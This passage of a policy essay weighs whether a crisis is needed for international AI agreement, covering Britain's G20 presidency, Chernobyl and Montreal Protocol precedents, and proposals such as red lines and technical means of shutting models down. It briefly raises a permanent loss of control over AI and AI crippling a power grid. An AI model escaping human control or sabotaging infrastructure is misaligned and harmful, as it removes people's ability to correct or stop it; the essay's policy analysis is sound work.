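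Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it can use the position to lead on global guardrails against loss of control of AI, but only with the support of the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) also urges Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers. A chair can put a subject on the agenda and propose a text, but it can't penalize states or pay them. Britain also has to settle its own position. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that its government was struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

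### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March, before most of these events, that better summits and clearer principles would not end the deadlock. The United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty because it can regulate at home if it chooses. Middle powers want access to AI more than they want rules. They conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes the harm from inaction too great to ignore.

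Wilkinson and colleagues cite precedents for crises prompting governments to act, including the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry computer worm of 2017. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Such crises concentrate attention, weaken those who block change and show hidden risks to everyone at once. Because the chance to act soon passes, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare in advance by drafting treaties that states could adopt quickly, agreeing on red lines, giving AI safety institutes legal powers to act in an emergency, and developing technical means of shutting models down.

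The strongest argument against relying on a crisis to make states contribute is that nobody can choose its size. A small crisis may change little. The attack on Hugging Face and the breach in Australia frightened experts and helped to produce an alert channel, but the leading source state still opposed robust regulation afterwards. A large crisis may be irreversible. Nuclear safety could improve after Chernobyl because the accident ended, whereas a permanent loss of control over AI would leave nobody in a position to negotiate.

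A crisis between those extremes could also make the race worse. A government that saw AI cripple a rival's power grid might conclude that it needed such systems before anyone else had them. Establishing who was responsible would take time, and each side could blame the other while the chance for agreement passed. The historical record also looks more encouraging than it should, because people remember the crises that led to treaties more readily than those that led to nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning and accept that past crises have not reliably produced good governance.

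The Montreal Protocol is a different precedent, because an alarming measurement led governments to act before a disaster had killed large numbers of people. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the treaty two years later, before research had firmly established the cause. For AI, the equivalent would be a test result that both the US and Chinese governments believed. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is a modest step towards such a result, and it doesn't require either government to trust the other's intentions.
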